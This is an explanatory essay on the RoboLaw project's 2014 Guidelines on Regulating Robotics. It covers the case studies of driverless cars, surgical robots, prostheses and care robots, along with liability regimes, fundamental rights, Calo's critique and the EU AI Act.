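# RoboLaw's 2014 "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics": Framework and Recommendations

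## What the Guidelines are and how they were made

The "Guidelines on Regulating Robotics" are a set of non-binding recommendations on robots and the law. RoboLaw, a European research project, published them on 22 September 2014 for lawmakers in the EU and its member states. They were the final product of the project's research grant. According to *RoboLaw* (2015), an article by the French law firm Lexing, the document has more than two hundred pages. Its core is a study of four kinds of machine: driverless cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots.

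By 2014 robots had long been common in factories, where they worked in controlled spaces, near trained staff, and under their own safety standards. Newer robots were intended for hospitals, homes and streets, where untrained people would use them and safety would depend much more on how people and robots interact. RoboLaw's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes this change. Robotics researchers and manufacturers had asked for a legal study, complaining that they could not properly judge their own risks and duties until somebody worked out how the law applied to their machines.

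The RoboLaw team mainly wanted to establish whether robots need new law or whether existing law can handle them. They concluded that it depends on the robot and the area of law. Some applications might call for new, narrow rules, while for many others a smart adaptation of existing law would probably be enough. The team thought robotics was too broad for a single answer, so they declined to define "robot" and considered the machines one class at a time.

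### The project

RoboLaw ran from 1 March 2012 to 31 May 2014. Erica Palmerini, a scholar of private law, coordinated it. It was the first project entirely about law and robotics to be funded by the European Commission's research programmes, according to *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017), a journal article in which six members of the team presented its main conclusions. The project cost €1,908,342, of which the EU paid €1,497,966, or 78%, according to *ROBOLAW*, a copy of the EU's project record. It took 27 months, three more than the partners had planned in RoboLaw's *Project Description*.

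Five universities shared the grant. RoboLaw's *Other members of consortium* has more on what the first three brought to it.

| Partner | Contribution | EU funding |
|---|---|---|
| Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, Pisa | Private law, human rights, biorobotics; project lead | €659,366 |
| Tilburg University | Law and ethics of technology | €454,600 |
| University of Reading | Systems engineering, especially implants | €159,600 |
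| Ludwig Maximilian University, Munich | Philosophy; method for the ethical analysis | €143,278 |
| Humboldt University, Berlin | Philosophy; report on human enhancement | €81,122 |

Pisa and Tilburg, which supplied the lawyers, received nearly three quarters of the EU funding. Of the four case studies, Tilburg led the one on driverless cars, Pisa led those on prostheses and care robots, and Pisa and Munich shared the one on surgical robots.

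The original proposal, as CORDIS reproduces it, included "a special focus on human enhancement", meaning technology that raises people's abilities above the normal human range. Enhancement stayed in the project, but in the case studies it became a longer-term question in the background of the work on prostheses.

Before turning to individual machines, the team surveyed existing law. They found no regulation specific to robots in the countries they examined, and compared how a selection of legal systems, including those of Italy, Germany, Japan and China, would treat some sample cases. Patent and copyright law seemed to fit robots easily, except on the question of who, if anyone, owns a work that a robot has produced. Data protection law was also mostly workable, though less so for small devices with no good way of communicating with their users. Liability looked harder, because when a robot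 learns and reacts to surroundings that nobody fully controls, a victim may struggle to trace an accident to any human decision. The survey is a fair argument against a blanket solution, since it found gaps only in particular areas.

The team also consulted people outside the universities. They sent online questionnaires to robot makers, insurers, trade unions, user associations, standards bodies and others, and invited selected groups to three public meetings, in Reading on 25 June 2013, Munich on 29 October 2013 and Pisa on 15 January 2014. The Munich meeting brought together insurance and car companies, trade unions, surgeons who operate with robots, and "cyborg associations", which speak for people with technology built into their bodies. The purpose was to decide which technologies most needed legal and ethical attention. The mix of participants matters a bit because an inquiry that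 begins with manufacturers asking for legal certainty could easily end up serving them, and the consultation at least gave unions and users a chance to contribute.

### The four case studies

*RoboLaw*, an October 2014 article for the robotics news site Robohub by Andrea Bertolini, a private-law researcher on the project, describes how the case chapters are laid out. Each chapter begins with engineers explaining how the technology works and what is holding it back. An ethical analysis follows, and then a legal one, in which the lawyers work out which rules already apply, what those rules encourage people to do, and whether that is desirable. If it is not, they look for alternatives. The chapter ends with recommendations that a legislator could turn into rules for that one kind of robot.

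The work on surgical robots shows how the steps connect. The team concentrated on the da Vinci system, in which a surgeon sits at a console and steers instruments inside the patient. A computer filters out the tremor of the surgeon's hands and scales the movements down. But Leenes and colleagues, citing the Guidelines, explain that the surgeon gets no proper sense of touch, which makes it harder to tell a tumour from healthy tissue. The EU's rules on medical devices strictly controlled the machine's safety and performance but did not cover the surgeon's ability to use it. An engineer's description of the console makes that gap look serious, because operating through it differs so much from ordinary surgery. The team therefore proposed special training, ending with an exam and a European certificate. Surgeons whom the project interviewed supported requirements of this kind, and this is one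 of the places where the consultation's influence is visible.

The ethical part of each chapter follows a method that the project set out in a separate report. The researchers collected the values that people raise in public debate and in the academic literature, looked at which values the design of a machine already favours, and put the results forward for democratic discussion, rather than letting a general moral theory settle the matter in advance. For driverless cars, the Tilburg group concluded that safety is important, but that people also care about comfort, privacy, freedom, equality and the pleasure of driving, and that a society might sometimes put one of these first.

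Bertolini names three criteria for choosing these four machines: how new the application is, how much it could affect society, and how relevant it is. Driverless cars could reduce fatal accidents and change how cities work. The other three belong to healthcare, where the consultancy McKinsey expected some of the largest gains. McKinsey forecast that by 2025 advanced robotics could be worth $1.7 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, with roughly half of that coming from longer and healthier lives. Bertolini gave these figures in a paper for the European Parliament, part of the collection *Upcoming Issues of EU Law* by Heusel, Ballesteros and colleagues (2014).

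Healthcare suited the project for political reasons as well. Europe's population was ageing, and the team expected a shortage of carers. The EU also has powers in public health, so it could act on recommendations in that area.

A more practical limit was what the project's own engineers knew. Each chapter needed a solid technical description, so the team left out drones, although Bertolini was sure that they would change daily life. It also left out military robots, with their "many complex political implications". Bertolini maintained that the method would work for any robot and hoped for funding to extend it. The claim seems plausible for drones but less so for weapons, because none of the four machines in the Guidelines is built to do harm. The choice of cases also makes it a little easier to argue that the law should encourage robots, because three of the four exist to help patients,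 disabled people or the elderly.

### The Parliament workshop and the companion texts

The team presented the Guidelines to the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on 24 September 2014, two days after publication. *Robot jurisprudence* (Siegel, 2014) reproduces *The Economist*'s report of both dates. *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* (Marini and Aprea, 2015), an Italian academic commentary, instead dates the Guidelines to May 2014, the month the project ended. The presentation took place at a workshop on upcoming issues of EU law, where robotics was one of five topics. *EP Paper on future of European Private International Law* (Kramer, 2014) lists the other four, which included intellectual property and the application of EU law in general.

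The effect of Bertolini's appearance is harder to establish. Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna's *Dr. Bertolini will present his research on the Regulation of Robotics* (2016) credits it with starting "an intense political debate" that led the Parliament to create a body on robotics and artificial intelligence. The timing fits, since the Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on the subject in April 2015. But Sant'Anna led the project and employed Bertolini, so it is not an independent source on his influence.

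For the workshop, Bertolini and Palmerini wrote "Regulating Robotics: A Challenge for Europe", usually called the Parliament paper here. It is much shorter than the Guidelines and covers a lot of the same ground. The two divided the chapters between them, and the Parliament paper records who wrote what:

- Palmerini wrote chapter 2 on the EU's role and its choice of legal instruments, chapter 3 on fundamental rights, section 5.1 on healthcare robots, and chapter 9 on human enhancement.
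- Bertolini wrote chapter 1 on the economic stakes, chapter 4 on the definition of robots, the rest of chapter 5 on how to decide when to regulate, and chapters 6, 7 and 8, which deal with the main legal issues, liability and standards.

The executive summary has no separate credit, so it is safest to treat it as joint work. These texts all present one team's view, so their agreement should not be given too much weight. Whole sentences from Palmerini's chapter on rights also appear in the project's final report, and Palmerini and Bertolini are both among the 2017 article's authors.

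### The legal terms

Palmerini highlights the principles of dignity, equality and solidarity in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, along with its more specific provisions on privacy, healthcare, consumer protection, the elderly and the integration of people with disabilities. A robot can threaten some of these and serve others, sometimes at the same time.

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an EU research policy under which innovation should be ethically acceptable and respond to the needs of society. Different disciplines are also supposed to work together and the people affected to have a say, which largely explains why RoboLaw had philosophers on the team and held public meetings.

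Lawyers distinguish hard law, which is binding, from soft law, which is not. Soft law includes codes of conduct and recommendations, such as the code for nanotechnology research that the Commission recommended in 2008. It can still have real effects. For example, a court deciding whether a manufacturer was careless may well consider whether the manufacturer followed the industry's voluntary technical standards.

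Liability determines who pays for harm. A robot cannot itself be liable under any of the legal systems the project studied, but its maker, owner or user can be. Under fault liability, that person pays only if they could have foreseen and avoided what the robot did. Under strict liability, they pay even if they did nothing wrong, for example because the law treats the robot as a dangerous object.

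Most robots are also products, and in 2014 the EU's central rule on harm from products was the Product Liability Directive of 1985. A directive is an EU law that each member state carries out through its own legislation. Marini and Aprea discuss the articles that matter for robots. Under Article 1, a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in the product. Under Article 6, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect, given how the producer presented it, what uses were reasonable and when it came onto the market. This is strict liability, but Article 4 still requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Under Article 7(e), the producer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

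These tests work poorly for new kinds of robot. Driverless cars have no record on the road, so it is unclear how much safety people may legitimately expect from them. The less scientists know about care robots, the more easily the robots' makers can use the defence in Article 7(e).

The last term, the technology-chilling effect, appears throughout the project's work. It means that legal risk discourages the development of a useful technology because its makers cannot predict or afford the cost. Bertolini's main example is the robotic prosthesis. Research is expensive and the first buyers are few, so a company that faced strict liability for every accident involving its artificial limb might decide never to build one. This argument about incentives is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of the effect. The Tilburg group, after studying the same problem for driverless cars, called a chilling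 effect only "a distinct possibility". The team also recognized the opposing argument that substantial liability may slow the development of robots but also make them safer, which may make people more willing to accept them.

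## Why there is no single robot law, and when new rules are needed

RoboLaw's first argument against a single law for robots is that "robot" has no agreed technical meaning in engineering or in law. The word comes from *R.U.R.*, a Czech play by Karel Čapek from the early 1920s, and before that from a Slavic word for forced labour. In the Parliament paper, part of the collection by Heusel and colleagues, Bertolini reviewed the common definitions and found that none worked. One dictionary describes a machine that looks like a human being and performs complex human acts such as walking or talking, which excludes robot vacuum cleaners. Defining a robot by its ability to work autonomously excludes some robots and includes cash dispensers, which work unattended but which hardly anyone would call robots. Roboticists offer more precise definitions, but each suits its author's own field, and they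 conflict with one another.

Leenes and colleagues proposed in 2017 that robots share the ability to run a program to carry out a task. They accept that this definition includes traffic lights, which they note South Africans already call robots. A category this wide is not much use to a court or a legislature, though it may be a fair account of the concept.

The team preferred to place each machine along five dimensions. Three familiar robots show how these work.

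| Dimension | What it describes | Driverless car | Da Vinci surgical robot | Robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | What the robot consists of, which may be software alone | Physical | Physical | Physical |
| Autonomy | Independence from human control | High | Low, since a surgeon steers it | High |
| Task | The service it provides | Transport | Surgery | Cleaning floors |
| Operating environment | Where people use it | Public roads | Operating theatre | Home |
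| Human-robot interaction | Its relationship with people | Carries passengers among other road users | Carries out a surgeon's movements inside a patient | Little contact |

A driverless car and a robotic vacuum cleaner are both highly autonomous, but they have little else in common that is legally relevant. Bertolini concludes that the differences between robots often matter more than the similarities, and dismisses the search for general "laws of robots" as "a mere science fiction exercise".

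This argument still requires definitions, but for narrower classes of robot. Bertolini points out in his Robohub article that driverless cars will not be allowed on the road until traffic law defines them. Leenes and colleagues admit that it is hard to choose how narrow the classes should be. A lawmaker could write rules for service robots, for personal care robots or for some narrower group, and could class a care robot for the elderly with medical robots or with robotic toys. The five dimensions describe a machine but don't settle which of its features should matter to the law. The team relied on what it called a functional approach to decide that.

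### The functional test

Bertolini starts from the view that the law already covers every robot, including those not yet invented. If someone built a time machine and the first traveller never came back, the traveller's spouse could sue the inventors, and a judge would have to decide the case under existing rules, because judges may not refuse to rule. A legislature that does nothing therefore leaves those rules to govern new technology. Bertolini suggests that opponents of robotics would often do better to keep the law as it is, since existing liability rules may stop some robots from reaching the market.

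The legal part of each case chapter applies the functional test, which has four steps:

1. Find the rules that already apply to the machine, given how engineers explain its workings.
2. Work out what those rules encourage makers, users and insurers to do. The answer depends on the market as well as the machine, including how many buyers there are and how much competition.
3. Weigh that result against fundamental rights and the benefit or harm that society can expect from the machine.
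4. Adapt a rule or add one only if the change would produce a better result. The change can help a technology along, or hold it back if it is highly undesirable.

Leenes and colleagues add a check in the middle of this process, asking whether a rule fails to achieve its own purpose or whether there is a good policy reason to want a different balance. They think product liability may fail at its purpose of making products safer, citing American research that found no measurable effect on safety. If it does fail, a lawmaker could have grounds for reform before considering any argument about rights.

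The Guidelines also warn lawmakers not to rely on unverified assumptions about what a rule will do. This is good advice, but the RoboLaw team could not fully follow it. Few of the robots in question were on sale in 2014, so the team drew most of its claims about incentives from economic reasoning and from other industries.

The weighing in step 3 is the least precise part of the test. It has no scale for comparing, say, a disabled person's access to a new device with a bystander's claim to full compensation, so two careful legislators could reach opposite results. Leenes and colleagues more or less accept this, since they treat the social desirability of a technology as a policy decision that governments must make. The test still helps to organise that decision.

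### Why autonomy is not enough

Bertolini argues that the law need not change just because machines act on their own or learn, though many people expect it to. The main counterexample is the robot vacuum cleaner, which operates unattended without raising any serious legal problem. A driverless car also operates unattended, but it could kill people, prevent a great many accidents and give elderly and disabled people more freedom to travel. Since the same trait matters a great deal in the car and hardly at all in the vacuum cleaner, it cannot be what justifies a new law.

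Bertolini allows one exception, for machines with "strong autonomy", a term from Gutman, Rathgeber and Syed. Such a machine would set its own goals, which might be a reason to treat it as a being with rights and duties. In 2014, Bertolini considered these machines science fiction, and also a bad idea, because people want robots that do what they are told.

The argument is convincing as long as it is limited to autonomy alone. The team's own reasoning still relies heavily on autonomy. In her section on healthcare, Palmerini warns that partly autonomous care robots may behave in unforeseen ways that an impaired user cannot control. Leenes and colleagues write that some degree of autonomy is what makes robotics a relevant field for regulators. It seems most sensible to treat autonomy as a reason to examine a machine closely, and to use the rest of the test to decide whether the machine needs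 a new rule.

### The robotic prosthesis

The prosthesis is RoboLaw's clearest example of a machine that needs new rules. A robotic arm or hand reads biological signals from its wearer, and an interface translates them into commands for the motors. The wearer uses it for all kinds of tasks, so the same failure that breaks a glass could injure the wearer and other people if it happens while the hand is on a steering wheel.

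Bertolini illustrates the problem with the case of Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian who had lost both arms and wore two prostheses, one of which took its signals from his nervous system. He had permission to drive a specially adapted car, and died in a road accident. Bertolini does not suggest that the prosthesis caused the crash, but somebody would have to find out whether it did, and a family suing the manufacturer would have to prove a defect.

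Robotic limbs already fall under strict product liability, which Bertolini fears will have a chilling effect. The maker cannot list in advance all the situations in which a limb might fail, and so cannot estimate the cost of liability. Insurers have the same problem. They also cannot spread the risk over millions of customers, as car insurers do, because only a limited number of people will buy a robotic limb. Bertolini expects that private companies would probably not offer cover.

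This is in some tension with the economic part of the Parliament paper, which repeats McKinsey's estimate that prostheses and exoskeletons could help more than 50 million people with impaired mobility in the developed world. That is not a small market. Bertolini's Robohub article avoids this tension by limiting the claim to the early stages of development. That is plausible, but it also suggests that special treatment should end, or at least be reviewed, if the market grows.

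Bertolini's rights argument relies mainly on Article 4 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU ratified in December 2010. It commits states to promote the development and availability of new technologies for disabled people, "giving priority to technologies at an affordable cost". Bertolini reads this as a possible duty to create a favourable legal framework, including different liability rules. There is a stronger case for the more modest reading that Article 4 gives the EU a good reason to treat prostheses better than other products. The passage does not mention liability, and a government could also promote these devices by funding research or subsidising purchases.

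The proposed change is a no-fault scheme, in which a fund would pay for every accident involving a prosthesis unless somebody caused it intentionally or it was unrelated to the device. Victims would not need to prove fault or a defect. In exchange, users could no longer sue the maker of a limb that had passed its safety certification. Makers would pay into the fund through a tax or a percentage of the price, and the state could contribute as a form of welfare policy. New Zealand has the most comprehensive scheme of this type, and Sweden and France have narrower ones.

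Victims would be paid more quickly and with more certainty, and less of the money would go on litigation, but they would normally receive less than a court would award. The levy could also raise the price of the limb, which would work against the convention's emphasis on affordability unless the state paid a good part of it.

A bigger worry is moral hazard, because a company that no longer fears lawsuits has less reason to take care. Bertolini proposes separating safety from compensation. Detailed technical standards, backed by administrative and criminal penalties, would keep the limbs safe, and the fund would pay for accidents. He also expects reputation to help, at least in competitive markets, but a market with few customers may not have much competition. The scheme would first have needed specific standards for robotic prostheses, which neither the international nor the European standards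 bodies had written as of 2014.

Bertolini also cites a 1994 American law that limited lawsuits against the makers of small planes. Accidents did not increase afterward, and according to research that Leenes and colleagues cite, they fell because the planes' users invested more in safety. This is evidence that less liability need not mean more accidents, but it applies only partly to prostheses, because a plane's owner can pay for better maintenance and training, while the wearer of a robotic hand can do much less about a fault in its software.

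There is a good case for some kind of special regime, because the existing rule may not serve either the maker or the injured wearer very well. The case for removing the maker's liability entirely is weaker, and depends on standards that did not yet exist.

### When to act

A lawmaker who accepts the test must still decide when to apply it. Leenes and colleagues describe this problem using David Collingridge's 1980 book on the control of technology. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time the effects are clear, change is expensive, drastic or impossible. Waiting can also discourage innovators as much as a bad law can, because it leaves them without a reliable legal environment.

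The Parliament paper comes down on the side of acting early, for three reasons:

- Many robots could arrive much sooner than people expect.
- Policy choices made now may create path dependency, meaning that they will narrow the choices available later.
- Other countries are already acting. South Korea, for example, passed a law to promote intelligent robots in 2008.

Path dependency is the most interesting of these. Early choices shape what follows, which is a reason to make them deliberately but also to worry about making them in ignorance, because a premature rule can be as hard to undo as a premature technology.

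Bertolini argues that if Europe's rules are too strict, companies elsewhere will develop the robots anyway and later sell them in Europe, built to foreign standards and values. This could well happen with a technology that Europe drives away. It is less clear that it would happen with a technology that Europe regulates, since the EU can require imported products to meet its own safety rules before they go on sale.

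In practice the team was more cautious than its general call for speed suggested. It was ready to propose a compensation scheme for prostheses, but Bertolini thought personal care robots had too many possible uses to say which alternative liability system would suit them best. Leenes and colleagues later recommended periodic evaluations and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless lawmakers renew it. The EU's revision of its medical device rules was a discouraging example. It began in 2008 and was still awaiting final approval in March 2017, and they thought it paid too little attention to cyberattacks on implants. Rules that expire or come up for review are probably the best available answer to the Collingridge dilemma, but such rules give manufacturers less of the certainty they wanted from RoboLaw.

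### Calo's case for treating robots as distinct

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the American law professor Ryan Calo (2015) gives the best reasons for thinking that RoboLaw divided the subject too finely. A similar dispute about the internet goes back to 1996, when the judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to a "law of the horse". People buy horses, sell them and get kicked by them, but a course collecting all these cases would miss the general principles of contract and injury law that decide them. Leenes and colleagues agree with Easterbrook and see no room for a separate law of robotics. Calo thinks that robots have three qualities which, especially in combination, will cause problems in many areas of law at once.

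The first quality is embodiment. American courts limited the liability of software makers early on, and hardly anyone would sue Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript. Robots also run on complicated code, often from many authors, but they can physically injure people. Calo's second quality, emergence, means useful behaviour that nobody could predict. It creates difficulties wherever the law depends on what a person could have foreseen.

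The third is social valence, the tendency of people to react to robots as if they were alive. Calo mentions a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. American courts do not normally compensate people for injuries suffered while saving their possessions, but Calo wonders whether that should hold when the attachment is deep and predictable. He expects the law to need a new category, halfway between a person and an object.

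Calo calls a technology exceptional if fitting it into society requires systematic changes to law or legal institutions to preserve or rebalance existing values. Railways qualify because they sped up the spread of negligence law, and radio because it led to its own federal commission. Calo does not propose a single code for robots, so he and RoboLaw disagree less than their slogans suggest.

Calo and RoboLaw also use "robot" somewhat differently. For Calo, a robot in the fullest sense has a body and can sense, process and act on the world. RoboLaw also includes programs that have no body and prosthetic limbs that become part of their wearers, so it is not surprising that it finds less in common among robots.

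RoboLaw's approach can be defended well on the grounds that Calo's qualities vary a great deal from robot to robot. The da Vinci system has a body, but a surgeon directs it. A software agent may behave unpredictably but cannot hit anyone. Wearers are less likely to see a prosthesis as a separate social being. The functional test can take account of each quality where it causes problems, without assuming that it causes them everywhere.

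This reply works better for social valence than for emergence. If unpredictable behaviour weakens the idea of foreseeability for cars, care robots and drones, solving the problem separately for each machine would be slow and could produce inconsistent rules. The team's own work leaves room for a shared solution. Palmerini suggests that some EU instruments could cover a theme, such as liability for damage, across several technologies. Bertolini would eventually like specialised authorities to set safety standards, which is close to Calo's suggestion that robotics may need its own regulatory institution. Calo's argument is therefore a good reason to supplement case-by-case analysis with some common rules and expertise, but not to replace it.

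### The AI Act

The EU's most important later choice was to regulate artificial intelligence, a technology at least as varied as robotics, through one general law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act's structure is closer to RoboLaw's advice than its broad scope suggests. In its original form, before a law called the Digital Omnibus amended it in 2026, the Act defined AI systems partly by their autonomy, but autonomy alone brought few duties. The heavier duties depended on use. Software that selected job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, while most everyday applications did not.

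For machines, the original Act built on existing product law. AI was high-risk if it was a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws required an outside body to assess the product. These included the laws on machinery and medical devices, so AI with a safety function in a surgical robot would normally have fallen under both the medical rules and the Act's general duties. For cars, the Act left most AI requirements to vehicle legislation. A single law still had to distinguish between kinds of machine, much as RoboLaw would have expected, although it imposed the same basic duties on high-risk systems in very different fields.

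The original Act departed further from the functional approach in its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. It presumed that a model posed a "systemic risk" if its training had used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a purely technical measure that roughly indicates capability. Bertolini's vacuum cleaner example shows the risk of such rules, because a technical trait can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. But the functional test can only be applied to an identifiable use and market. A prosthesis has countless uses but is still a limb with one wearer, whereas a general-purpose model may end up in almost any product, and its developer cannot know in advance which ones.

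## Fundamental rights and the promotion of innovation

Under the functional test, lawmakers judge a robot partly by its effect on fundamental rights. In the Parliament paper, Palmerini writes that these rights limit what robots may do to people and help lawmakers identify robots that deserve encouragement.

The limits apply in stages. Designers should build protection for dignity, identity, health and privacy into the machine. For example, Leenes and colleagues suggest that a robot's camera could blur faces automatically. Makers should also inform users about the risks. If neither step can prevent the harm, Palmerini thinks the responsible course is not to produce the robot. She adds that a moratorium or legal ban could support this, but gives no example of a robot that would warrant either.

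Existing rights may also have to expand. Leenes and colleagues, citing the Guidelines, suggest that a prosthesis should have the same constitutional protection as the body once it becomes part of the wearer. An office then couldn't make the wearer switch it off, except perhaps for safety, and searching its recordings would count as searching a person.

When rights are treated as goals, they justify favourable rules for robots that help to fulfil them, such as the no-fault scheme for prostheses. The Charter provisions below matter most for care robots, though Palmerini also lists others, including non-discrimination and justice. Each provision below can count both for and against the same robot.

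| Charter provision | How a care robot could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity (Title I) | More independence in daily tasks | Loss of human contact and of control over one's life |
| Privacy and personal data (Articles 7 and 8) | Care at home instead of in a nursing home | Constant monitoring, including of relatives and visitors |
| Rights of the elderly (Article 25) | Help with staying socially active | Isolation, if the robot replaces visits |
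| Integration of people with disabilities (Article 26) | Help with moving, fetching and shopping | Dependence on the device |
| Health care (Article 35) | Reminders to take medicine, contact with professionals | Unforeseen behaviour that an impaired user cannot control |

The Charter supports the goals less firmly than the limits. Article 52(5) separates rights from "principles", which guide legislation but can be used in court only to interpret or review it. The official explanations of the Charter give Articles 25 and 26 as examples of principles. A disabled person therefore could not use Article 26 to demand favourable rules for care robots in court, whereas people can enforce their right to privacy where EU law applies. The Charter allows lawmakers to favour these robots but does not require them to.

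RRI supports both jobs, since its demand for ethical acceptability corresponds to the limits and its focus on social needs corresponds to the goals. According to CORDIS, the project took both requirements as its reference points. Leenes and colleagues warn against treating consultation, the third element of RRI, as a cure-all. They cite Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens, who point out that powerful groups have more influence over how everyone understands the problem. This is a particular worry with care robots, because a person with dementia is much less able to take part in a consultation than a manufacturer or an insurer.

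### Care robots

Robot-Era, an EU-funded project, developed three different robots that worked together: one helped a person at home, another carried goods through the building, and the third went out to the shops. A system like this could let someone with limited mobility live alone for longer, but it could also take away a neighbour's reason to visit.

Marini and Aprea's *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics* summarises the dangers that the Guidelines identify. A vulnerable user who loses human contact may also lose control over their own life, and others may begin to treat them as an object. If relatives communicate through the robot, it will collect their data too. Whether a robot isolates its user probably depends on whether it replaces human care or adds to it, and that depends as much on how families and care services use the robot as on its design.

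Leenes and colleagues consider some interference with autonomy inevitable. Even a simple monitoring robot overrides its user when it turns off a forgotten cooker. They cite Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who fear a slide towards "authoritarian robotics", in which a machine keeps elderly people indoors for their own safety. But monitoring can also increase freedom, because people who know that help will come may feel able to go out more and risk mistakes.

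A smart home for a man with dementia offers one practical compromise. Its designers consulted him and adapted the technology to his needs. The cooker and taps turned off automatically after some time, but he could override the system. The example is encouraging, but it is only one case, and an override helps only while the user understands what he is overriding.

Privacy is harder to protect through design. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and explicit consent is one way to make them lawful. A robot that gives out medication arguably makes such decisions. Leenes and colleagues ask whether its user must agree to each decision or only once, whether visitors must agree as well, and whether a dependent person's consent is fully informed. They also ask whose interests the robot will serve. An insurer that owns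 the robot might program it to encourage habits the insurer approves of, and relatives may have their own reasons for wanting control.

### When rights conflict

Leenes and colleagues call Europe's shared rights an "anchor point" for resolving such dilemmas, but do not rank those rights. They also acknowledge that governments see innovation as a solution to social problems, and that aims such as security tend to override other values. In their view, constant trade-offs make the protection of rights "not self-evident".

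Beyond weighing, the team mainly offers ways to reduce a conflict or understand it better. Designers can look for compromises like the override, and regulators can find out which values matter to the people affected. Leenes and colleagues also recommend the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which builds on the work of the economist Amartya Sen. Regulators using it would judge a policy by what people are actually able to do and be. For a care robot, they would ask whether the user can lead more of the life they want, which is a better question than whether the robot is safe. The approach still doesn't settle which capability should come first when a robot improves one but worsens another.

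Article 52(1) of the Charter contains a more exact test. Any limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, pursue a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. A cooker that turns itself off but allows an override would pass more easily than a locked kitchen, because it reduces the danger with less interference. The test applies to public authorities rather than robot makers, so it would matter mainly if a law or a public care service required such features. It can rule out needlessly restrictive options, but if the override leaves a greater risk of fire, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

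### Why healthcare

Palmerini singles out healthcare because she sees the greatest social need there, as well as serious risks to rights. Demand for care and its cost are both rising, while patients are more vulnerable than most users and in close contact with the machines. She therefore wants stricter safety standards for medical and care robots than for robots in general use. She also wants more support for their makers, since private investors do not find the sector attractive enough and clinical trial procedures suit medicines better than robots. These aims are compatible, but stricter standards cost money, so the support would have to be large enough to offset the added cost.

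Palmerini bases the EU's powers on Article 35 of the Charter, which covers the right to health care, and Article 168 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers public health. CORDIS cites Article 152, the public health article's number before the Lisbon Treaty. Palmerini adds that differing national rules could obstruct the free movement of goods, a problem the EU had already tackled for medicines with a 2001 directive on clinical trials.

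She concludes that the EU is "in the best position possible" to act, which is true of medical devices but less so of care. Article 168 allows the EU to set quality and safety standards for medical devices but leaves the organisation and delivery of health services to member states. The Charter does not extend the EU's powers. The EU can therefore regulate the safety of medical robots, but member states largely decide whether to replace a night nurse with one.

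### The argument about foreign standards

The team asked the EU to support some robots and to avoid driving others away. Leenes and colleagues describe the dilemma as how to stimulate innovation, or at least not stifle it, while preventing unreasonable risks to safety and rights. Bertolini warns that strict rules make it more expensive for European companies to start, so competitors elsewhere push them out of the market. The competitors' robots, built to foreign standards, are later sold in Europe, which defeats the purpose of the strict rules.

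CORDIS names China and South Korea as countries whose values the robots might reflect. It also warns that blocking a robot because it seems unsafe could be even worse than leaving the law unclear. That warning is hard to reconcile with Palmerini's willingness to consider bans. Bertolini accepts in his footnotes that a ban could work if the authorities can enforce it and the public does not press for the product.

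The argument wrongly treats all strict rules alike. Rules on research and testing bind only those who work in Europe, so they could well drive development abroad, but rules on sale also bind importers. Wherever its maker is based, a medical device sold in the EU needs a CE marking, which indicates that it meets EU requirements. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 likewise treated a company that imported a product into the EU as its producer. A foreign maker therefore could not escape these rules when selling in Europe, though it might first gain experience and customers in a more lenient home market.

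The da Vinci surgical robot, from an American company, shows that market-access rules can bind imports, but only on the matters they address. The robot had to meet the EU's requirements for medical devices, but these left a gap on surgeons' training and did not give patients access to the robot's record of their operation. Bertolini is right that the foreign designer's choices will prevail where Europe has no rule. That is a reason to write better rules, which need not be looser.

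Newer EU laws cover more foreign companies. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers those that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, and the AI Act covers those that place AI systems on the EU market. These laws make it harder to assume that imported robots will escape European standards, but their effect depends on enforcement and on whether companies find the European market worth the cost of compliance. If a company keeps its robot out of Europe, Europeans lose the robot's benefits but do not import its maker's values.

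Countries that promote robots may not have lower standards, either. South Korea's 2008 law, which Bertolini cites, aims to improve citizens' quality of life as well as the economy. Palmerini has similar aims for healthcare robots.

Marini, by contrast, accuses the EU institutions of an ostrich policy, in which they look only at the benefits of robotics because they fear that law will slow research. Bertolini would reject both extremes. In his Robohub article, he says it is equally partial to fear that regulation will stifle innovation and to fear that robots will be disruptive without it.

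### Human enhancement

The technology behind robotic limbs and implants could be used for enhancement as well as for therapy, which only restores health or normal functioning. Palmerini thinks the line between the two is unstable, because ideas of health, disability and normality change over time and between cultures. Leenes and colleagues discuss Neil Harbisson, who has an antenna fixed in his skull that turns colours into sound. The antenna serves both purposes, because it compensates for his inability to see colour and also lets him perceive colours outside the human range.

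The distinction between therapy and enhancement persists because institutions rely on it. Health systems and insurers use it to decide what to pay for, and in 2014 the EU's strict rules on medical devices did not cover devices intended purely for enhancement. Leenes and colleagues add that the choice of metaphor can determine in advance which policy seems right. People who describe enhancement as a slippery slope tend to want to prevent it, while those who call it a lifestyle choice tend to see no need for regulation.

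Palmerini does not think individual choice can settle the question of human enhancement, since widespread use would put pressure on everyone else to be enhanced too. People must remain free to refuse and have real alternatives. Some deaf people already decline cochlear implants because they regard deafness as part of their identity rather than a disability. Access to enhancement must also be fair, and the law must protect unenhanced people from discrimination.

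Her argument from dignity is less convincing. She fears that enhancement will make people more alike. This could happen if everyone felt obliged to buy the same improvements, but Harbisson's antenna makes him more unusual.

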